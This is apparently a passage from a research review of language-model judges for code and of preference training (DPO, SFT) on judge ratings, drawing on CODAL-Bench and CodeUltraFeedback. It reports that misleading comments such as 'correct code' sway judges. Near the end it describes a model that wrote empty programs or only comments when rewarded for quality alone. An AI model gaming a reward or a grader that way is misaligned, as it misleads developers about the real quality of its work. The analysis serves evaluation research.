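For models trained without comments, putting comments back into the test lowered accuracy on correctness by 3.9 and 6.2 points. Liu and colleagues report these drops as 6.2% and 10.4%, relative to the original scores. Efficiency and security changed by less than two points. Part of the loss may come from the models' unfamiliarity with comments. Models trained with comments did worse on average, but not consistently. Mistral-7B improved slightly on correctness but fell from 91.8% to 79.2% on security.

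*CodeJudgeBench* found the opposite for correctness. Across 12 general and specialised judges, removing comments lowered accuracy from 70.3% to 69.3%, while showing the judge the whole reply, including any text around the code, raised it to 71.4%. Individual judges varied, and Claude 4 Sonnet did 1.3 points better without comments.

The way the pairs were made may explain the disagreement. In CodePrefBench's correctness pairs, a person wrote the right answer and a model wrote the wrong one. If models comment more than people do, a judge that prefers commented code will lean towards the wrong answer. In CodeJudgeBench, models wrote both answers, so comments favour neither side and can help the judge follow the code. Liu and colleagues similarly suggest that models may decorate faulty code with "good-looking" comments. Whether comments mislead a judge probably depends on who wrote them and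 what they say, as the false descriptions in Moon and colleagues' experiment also indicate. The July 2026 version of *CodeJudgeBench* adds tests with misleading comments and changed variable names, and reports that both affected all its judges.

CODAL-Bench's designers could therefore safely strip comments from the responses before a judge grades efficiency. Doing the same for readability or explanation would delete much of what those criteria reward. For those criteria, the judge has to distinguish helpful comments from pointless ones, and none of these experiments measured whether it does.

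### Length and the judge's own model family

People who use judge models often suspect them of favouring long answers. Moon and colleagues came closest to measuring this directly. They added up to eight unused functions to Python programs, which made the average program about six times as long. Gemini 2.0 Flash then accepted 89% of the working programs, up from 80%, and 53% of the faulty ones, up from 37%. A single unused function had no consistent effect across the judges. Moon and colleagues point out that the additions also made the programs look more complex, so length may not be the only cause.

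In *Bias in the Loop*, judges were less likely to choose an answer when a note described it as "long and highly detailed". This result shows how judges respond to the note's wording, not to length, so it doesn't contradict the previous point. The note didn't make the answer any longer, and it also described the other answer as "concise, to-the-point", which sounds like praise.

The effect of length is particularly hard to test for explanations, because a thorough explanation is usually longer. A clean experiment would pad an explanation with restatements that add no information and check whether its score rises. In the comparison of choices made in chat, judges tended to prefer longer explanations than developers did. This suggests that length itself may sway judges, but the longer explanations may also have contained more information.

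The evidence that judges favour code from their own model family is weaker still. Three results bear on it:

- In *Bias in the Loop*, telling a judge that its own family had written an answer hardly changed its choices of code. This tests the label, whereas a judge might respond to a familiar style without any label.
- *CodeJudgeBench* found that judges' relative accuracy varied with which model had written the code. QwQ, for example, did much better on programs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet than on programs by Gemini. But the benchmark appears to take both answers in a pair from the same model, so a judge has no relative to favour.
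- When Liu and colleagues had one model write programs and a second model criticise them, the critic accepted 17.9% without changes if it was the larger of the two. When an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reviewed its own programs, it accepted 27.2%, and a 70-billion-parameter one accepted 21.6% of its own.

Liu and colleagues interpret the last result as consistent with self-favouritism, but there are simpler explanations. The small model may have accepted more because it overlooked more faults, and the large model may have accepted more because its own programs were better than the small model's. They didn't test the fourth combination, a small critic reviewing a large model's code, and even that test wouldn't fully separate favouritism from skill.

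Testing whether a judge favours models from its own family requires answers from several families, with their quality established independently by running tests or asking programmers. A biased judge would give its own family's answers higher marks than other answers of equal quality. CODAL-Bench can't provide this test. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave its highest average score there to GPT-4-Turbo, a model from the same company, but GPT-4-Turbo may have written the best answers. Until such a test exists, a simple precaution is to use a judge from a family that isn't among the models being compared.

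### What reduces these effects

To reduce these biases, Moon and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash write at least three test cases for the task and then work through the program with them, without running anything. This cut the effect of false descriptions on accuracy from 11–13 points to a little over 3, probably because the judge wrote the tests from the task alone, which gave it a separate account of what the code should do. The comment "correct code" still raised the share of working programs it accepted by 8 points, about as much as before, but its effect on faulty programs fell from 11.7 points to 6.7. However, accuracy on unaltered programs dropped from 71.6% to 66.8%. Running the tests would be better wherever possible, because comments can't change the result.

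Grading answers one at a time keeps their order from affecting the judge, but it can make the judge's results less informative. When judges in *CodeJudgeBench* scored each program from 1 to 5, about half of the pairs ended in a tie. When QwQ-32B gave the two programs different scores, it was right 86% of the time. If a coin toss settled its ties, it would be right on about 69% of all pairs, below the 77% it reached when it compared the programs directly.

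Judging each pair in both orders doubles the cost, and the two verdicts may conflict. Counting a conflict as a tie is reasonable. Dropping conflicts makes the judge look more accurate than it is, as happened with the highest-scoring chat judge in the comparison with developers' choices, so researchers who drop them should report how many there were. If the judge may declare ties, the study of summaries recommends separating full reversals from cases where the judge called a tie in only one order. When the verdicts conflict, Zhao and colleagues suggest running tests or asking a person, who should look at the code before seeing the judge's verdict.

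A judge that gives every response a 7 will pass any test for bias, so testing also needs to check that scores change when they should. *Judge Reliability Harness*, a software library for testing judges, checks both that scores stay the same when an edit preserves the meaning and that they change when an edit alters it. To test a readability judge, a team could take well-commented functions from its own code and make two altered copies of each. One copy would have an added line saying that an expert wrote it, and the other would have its useful comments replaced by remarks like "set low to 0". The first copy should get the same score as the original, and the second should get a lower one.

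## What happens when models are trained on preference ratings

Developers can use a judge model's ratings to train models as well as to score them. In 2024, Weyssow and colleagues used CodeUltraFeedback to retrain CodeLlama-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2023. Its CODAL-Bench score rose, but how much it rose, and why, depends heavily on which model judged the answers.

### From four marks to one pair

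GPT-3.5 had marked four answers to each instruction. Weyssow and colleagues made a preference pair from the highest-marked and lowest-marked answers, breaking ties at random. For the ternary-search instruction, GPT-4's answer (marked 5) was preferred to CodeLlama-13B's (marked 2), and the answers by DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B (4) and Mistral-7B (3) were not used.

Reducing the marks to a pair loses information. A pair with marks of 5 and 1 counts the same as a pair with marks of 4 and 3, although the judge is more likely to have ranked the second pair wrongly. If all four answers got the same mark, the random tie-break would produce a pair with no preference behind it, and the researchers don't mention removing such cases. The pair also leaves out the judge's reason. GPT-3.5 praised the comments in GPT-4's answer, but the model is trained only on two texts that differ in many ways. Preferred answers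 tended to be slightly longer than rejected ones, so the model could learn to write more.

The researchers hoped that a varied pool of models would keep the trained model from imitating just one of them. They point out that on 73% of the instructions, the top answer came from a model other than GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. This figure overstates the variety, because with four models drawn at random from 14, about half of the instructions would have no answer from either GPT model. Where at least one did answer, a GPT model came first a little over half the time.

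### What DPO does with a pair

The training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which compares the model in training with a frozen copy of it from before DPO began. For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability that the model in training writes answer y, and q(y) the probability that the frozen copy does. If w is the preferred answer and l the rejected one, the standard DPO loss for the pair is:

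```
margin = log(p(w) / q(w)) - log(p(l) / q(l))
loss   = -log(sigmoid(beta * margin))
```

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^−z), turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs, which raises the odds of w relative to l. The constant beta controls how far the model moves from the frozen copy. With a large beta, a small shift brings the loss close to zero, so the model stays closer to the copy.

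Yin and colleagues print the usual formula, but Weyssow and colleagues print one that takes the logarithm of the difference between the two ratios instead of the difference between their logarithms. This must be a misprint, because the two models are identical at the start of training, so both ratios are 1 and their difference is 0, which has no logarithm. The misprint probably didn't affect Weyssow and colleagues' results, since they trained with a standard software library.

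The loss can fall even when the preferred answer becomes less likely, as Yin and colleagues show with an example of three possible answers. Suppose the frozen copy gives the preferred answer a probability of 0.3, the rejected one 0.2, and an unrated third answer 0.5. The margin starts at 0 and the loss at 0.69. If training changes the probabilities to 0.2, 0.01 and 0.79, then with a beta of 1 the loss falls to 0.07. The preferred answer is now less likely, and the model usually writes the third answer, which could be better or worse. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can't produce this result, because it directly raises the probability of the example answer.

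The same effect appeared in real models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. During DPO, the probabilities of the preferred answers, the rejected answers and similar variants all fell, while probability shifted towards whichever answer was already most likely. The preferred answers became less likely even when DPO came after SFT.

### The retrained CodeLlama

Weyssow and colleagues retrained CodeLlama-7B-Instruct in three ways: SFT alone, on about 96,000 instructions with answers by GPT-4; DPO alone, on 9,500 preference pairs; and SFT followed by DPO. They trained a small set of added weights on a compressed copy of the model, so one graphics card with 24 GB of memory was enough.

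| Version | GPT-3.5 judges, GPT-3.5's answers as reference | GPT-3.5 judges, GPT-4's answers as reference | GPT-4 judges, GPT-4's answers as reference | HumanEval+ pass@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 6.00 | 5.46 | 4.72 | 33.2% |
| SFT | 6.51 | 5.83 | 5.84 | 45.6% |
| DPO | 7.15 | 6.79 | 5.08 | 35.8% |
| SFT, then DPO | 7.36 | 7.08 | 5.85 | 36.7% |

The full training raised the score from 6.00 to 7.36 when GPT-3.5 was the judge and used its own answers as the reference. WizardCoder-33B, a model almost five times as large, scored 6.85. The efficiency score rose from 6.16 to 7.89, but GPT-3.5 never ran the programs, so this isn't evidence that they became faster.

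With GPT-4 as the judge, the retrained model scored 5.85, up from 4.72 before retraining. SFT alone had already raised the score to 5.84. The retrained model beat CodeLlama-34B (5.36) but trailed WizardCoder-33B (6.75) and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B (6.32).

### When one model supplies the ratings and the grades

GPT-3.5 rated the answers used for training and then graded the trained model. The training pairs did not include the 500 benchmark prompts, so the model had learned what GPT-3.5 rates highly and applied it to new tasks, rather than simply memorising good answers. But its score would rise whether GPT-3.5 gives high ratings to readable code or to code that only looks readable. If GPT-3.5 overrates long comments, for example, the training teaches the model to write long comments, and the same bias then raises its score.

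The middle two columns of scores partly separate these effects, because they use the same references and differ only in the judge. Adding DPO after SFT raised the score by 1.25 points with GPT-3.5 as the judge and by 0.01 with GPT-4. If the standard deviation is 2, as assumed earlier, the margin of error on such a difference is about ±0.25, so the GPT-4 scores show no detectable benefit from adding DPO.

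GPT-4 is not a neutral judge here either, because GPT-4 models wrote both the SFT answers and the references. SFT alone raised the score by 1.12 points with GPT-4 as the judge but by only 0.37 with GPT-3.5. Each judge's scores rose more from the stage of training that used the matching OpenAI model. Still, DPO without SFT raised the score from GPT-4 by 0.36 points, so the gains from the preference pairs do not seem to be limited to GPT-3.5's scores.

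Human ratings could have helped answer the question, but two of the researchers rated 100 responses, all from the fully trained model. In the same time, they could have rated 50 from that model and 50 from the original, without knowing which model wrote each response.

The circularity also makes it hard to decide when to stop training. Weyssow and colleagues found that results kept improving over five passes through the pairs, even after the model ranked every training pair correctly, which is usually a sign of overfitting. If they measured improvement by GPT-3.5's grades, the extra passes may have improved the code or only fitted the model more closely to GPT-3.5's grading.

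### What DPO did to correctness

The HumanEval+ results don't depend on a judge. SFT raised pass@1 from 33.2% to 45.6%, but adding DPO lowered it to 36.7%, erasing about 70% of the gain. The model solved about 15 fewer of the 164 problems at the first attempt, though Weyssow and colleagues call this a "slight reduction". With ten attempts per problem, the score fell from 79.3% to 69.5%.

One likely cause is that nobody tested the answers in the pairs. GPT-3.5 hardly distinguished working programs from broken ones in the check described earlier, so in some pairs it probably rated a well-commented program that fails above a plain one that works. Removing pairs whose preferred answer fails its tests would fix this, but someone would first have to write tests for CodeUltraFeedback's instructions.

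### Whether to use SFT, DPO or both

Yin and colleagues compared the methods on pairs that don't have this problem. For most of the qualities they studied, they chose both answers from programs that had passed all their tests, and used tools to decide which was better. To compare efficiency, for example, they paired the solutions that needed the fewest and the most processor instructions. They trained six models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and tested them on 500 contest-style problems, with five attempts at each.

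The table gives averages over the six models, calculated from the published scores. Each figure is the share of problems on which at least one attempt passed the tests and had the quality being measured, except for security, which is a rate on a separate benchmark.

| Quality | Original | SFT | DPO | SFT, then DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 12.3% | 16.9% | 14.0% | 16.0% |
| Security | 73.0% | 86.8% | 74.6% | 87.0% |
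| No structural warnings | 10.8% | 14.5% | 11.5% | 13.6% |
| Efficiency | 10.5% | 12.8% | 10.9% | 12.5% |
| Low complexity | 4.8% | 15.1% | 9.3% | 14.1% |
| Conciseness | 8.0% | 11.6% | 9.1% | 12.0% |

SFT clearly beats DPO on every quality. Yin and colleagues expected this for the first three, where a program that passes all its tests or has no warnings can't score any higher. They expected SFT followed by DPO to be best for the other three, where a better program may remain undiscovered and moving away from the example answers could help the model find it.

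They conclude that the results support this, but the averages provide little evidence for it. On efficiency, the combination beat SFT for four of the six models, by 0.2 to 0.4 percentage points, or one or two problems out of 500. It did worse than SFT for the other two, once by 2.6 points. On complexity, SFT alone was better for five of the six models.

Adding DPO looks better if we count only programs that work. Among those, the share more concise than the baseline rose from 92.6% with SFT alone to 96.0% with SFT and DPO, and the share more efficient rose from 83.6% to 86.2%. DPO seems to have slightly improved the working programs but reduced their number. Broken programs in the efficiency and complexity pairs can't explain that reduction, since both programs in each pair had passed. The shift away from the example answers is a more likely cause, and it may also have contributed to CodeLlama's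 loss of correctness.

Someone who can run tests and discard the failures might accept this trade. Someone who takes the model's first answer probably shouldn't.

Yin and colleagues also propose a method that mixes the two losses. It relies mostly on SFT while the model gives the preferred answer a low probability, then gives DPO more weight as that probability rises. It had the best average for conciseness, at 12.6%, but its 15.5% average for correctness was below that of SFT alone. Its main advantage over running SFT and then DPO is speed, since training for correctness took 219 minutes instead of 344.

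### Five more models on CODAL-Bench

Sivapiran and Uddin had each model produce its own training pairs. The model wrote programming tasks based on existing code and answered each task several times, and the researchers ran the answers. Each pair consisted of an answer that passed, marked as preferred, and one that failed, marked as rejected. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to grade their models on CODAL-Bench, but not to label these pairs.

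They made one set of pairs for correctness and another for CODAL-Bench's five preferences, using different prompts for each preference. They don't explain how they decided which answer was, say, more readable. If they again chose by running the code, the preferred answer in a readability pair could be the less readable of the two.

The experiments used Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, CodeLlama-7B and two sizes of DeepSeek-Coder, each in a base version, which has only learned to continue text, and a version already tuned to follow instructions. Every model went through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first, then either direct preference optimization (DPO) or BoNBoN, a related method that teaches a model to imitate the best of several sampled answers.

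Their main conclusion is that preference scores improve more consistently than correctness. In the most striking example, the base CodeLlama-7B's preference score rose by 75%, from 0.48 to 0.84 out of 10, while its correctness fell by 40%. Both percentages are calculated from very low starting scores. The 40% fall matches the model's drop on HumanEval after DPO from 3.0% to 1.8%, or from five problems solved to three. On MBPP, another set of short Python problems, the same model improved from 55.6% to 60.8%.

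An average of 0.48 shouldn't be possible when the lowest rating is 1. Presumably, answers the judge couldn't grade counted as 0, in which case the score mostly reflects how often the model produced something gradable. The score for the instruction-tuned CodeLlama-7B has a similar problem. The model scored 0.60 here but 6.00 in the original CODAL-Bench experiment, which also used GPT-3.5 as the judge. Its HumanEval scores in the two studies are close, at 39.0% and 37.9%, so the problem was probably in the CODAL-Bench test here rather than in the model.

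The other four instruction-tuned models have more plausible scores.

| Instruction-tuned model | Before | SFT | SFT, then DPO | SFT, then BoNBoN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 5.42 | 5.15 | 6.53 | 6.46 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 7.59 | 7.58 | 7.58 | 7.48 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-7B | 6.19 | 6.26 | 6.20 | 6.22 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 3.35 | 3.34 | 3.32 | 3.33 |

Only Llama-3-8B clearly improved, gaining 1.11 points with DPO. This is good evidence that preference training can raise a CODAL-Bench score even when the judge didn't label the pairs. Most of the other changes are close to zero. Sivapiran and Uddin report that training helped instruction-tuned models almost as often on correctness (51% of cases) as on preferences (53%), but the average relative gain was larger for preferences, at 10.6% against 4.9%.

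The study also can't show whether training for readability makes programs fail more often. The two sets of pairs were separate, so the models scored for correctness were apparently not the ones scored on CODAL-Bench. Testing every trained model for correctness and on CODAL-Bench would answer the question.

### Training compared with sampling more answers

Even a real improvement may not justify the training, because a developer could instead have the original model write several answers and keep the best one. Kadam compared 66 published techniques with this alternative, using Gemma 4 31B, an open model. For each of the ten techniques that involve training, Kadam retrained Gemma on the original data or on data built by the same recipe. For the alternative, a ranker based on static analysers picked the best answer.

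Seven of the ten trained models beat a single answer from the original model on every measure of the quality they targeted. Only three beat the better of two answers, and none beat the best of about four. These counts are rough because they ignore margins of error. In a separate comparison across several models, training beat sampling by more than the margin of error only on the number of warnings from the analysers used in training. The gains didn't carry over to judge models' ratings, a measure of complexity or security tests.

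This is the same problem as with GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama, with an analyser in place of the judge. In the worst cases, a model learns to satisfy the measure without doing the task. Kadam describes a model that learned to write empty programs or nothing but comments when its developers rewarded it only for quality. Kadam recommends giving credit for quality only when the code passes its tests, and evaluating the result with a different measure from the one used in training. Few studies do both. Of the 124 training studies in the review, 92% measured correctness, but only 12% measured any quality other than the one they were trying to improve.

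Training can still take less compute overall for a team that uses a model heavily. In Kadam's experiments, training took between several hours and a few days, but most of the trained models then needed only one call per task, instead of the four needed to choose the best of four answers.

### Equal shares in the training data

CodeUltraFeedback is balanced for training as well as testing, with 1,900 training pairs for each of the five preferences after the benchmark prompts are removed. Equal shares could plausibly keep a model from improving on one preference at the expense of the others, but Weyssow and colleagues trained only on this mixture, so they could not compare it with an unbalanced one.

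The closest evidence comes from reward models. Paul and colleagues trained theirs on more than 350,000 pairs of programs covering five qualities, after a first stage on about 110,000 more general pairs. The main part of the loss resembles DPO's:

```
loss = -log(sigmoid(score(w) - score(l)))
```

DPO uses beta times the change in an answer's log-probability in place of the reward model's score.

Paul and colleagues also trained five versions of their 8-billion-parameter model, each on one quality, to see how the qualities affect each other. The table shows how often each model picked the better program.

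| Quality tested | Trained on all five | Trained on this quality only | Best model trained only on a different quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 91.8% | 90.3% | 78.7% |
| Speed | 83.7% | 82.7% | 67.8% |
| Memory use | 92.0% | 83.7% | 73.1% |
| Readability | 86.1% | 71.1% | 62.3% |
| Security | 93.3% | 87.3% | 75.6% |

The model trained on all the qualities did better on each one than the model trained on that quality alone. The gains are small for correctness and speed, and the one for speed could easily be due to chance, but they are large for memory, security and especially readability. Learning about other qualities apparently didn't hurt performance, and may have helped.

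The amount of data is another possible explanation. Paul and colleagues don't report matching the sizes of the training sets, and a model trained on all the pairs would normally have many more examples in its training set than one trained on a single quality. They did control for size when they tested programming languages, using 50,000 pairs in each case. A model trained on all eight languages averaged 85.3%, compared with 78.6% for one trained only on Python. Variety can therefore help when the amount of data is fixed, but they didn't run the same test for qualities.

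Stating the quality to judge also helped. Most of the training examples began with a note naming it, and a model trained without these notes averaged 87.9% instead of 89.8%. Merging the weights of separately trained specialists into one model worked much worse, at 77.1%.

These results don't show whether equal shares help, because they compare training on five qualities with training on one, not even and uneven mixtures of the same five. Sivapiran and Uddin also used equal shares and suggest that their results validate the approach, but they didn't train on an uneven set either. None of these studies therefore tests whether balance helps in training.

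A test would need fairly modest resources. Someone could train two models on 9,500 pairs each, one with CodeUltraFeedback's 1,900 pairs per preference and the other with 5,700 pairs for readability and 950 for each of the other preferences. The extra readability pairs would have to come from new ratings made in the same way. Both models could then answer the 500 CODAL-Bench prompts, and a judge that had no part in rating the training data could score the answers. Repeating this with a different preference in the majority would show whether the result holds generally.

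Equal numbers of pairs also don't give each preference equal influence. In DPO, a pair affects the model less once the model favours the preferred answer by a wide margin. When beta times the margin is 3, a pair has about a tenth of the weight it had at the start. If a model quickly learns to add comments, the readability pairs will soon have little effect, and harder preferences will dominate the rest of training. The best mixture might therefore include more pairs for the hardest preferences to learn, and could differ between models.
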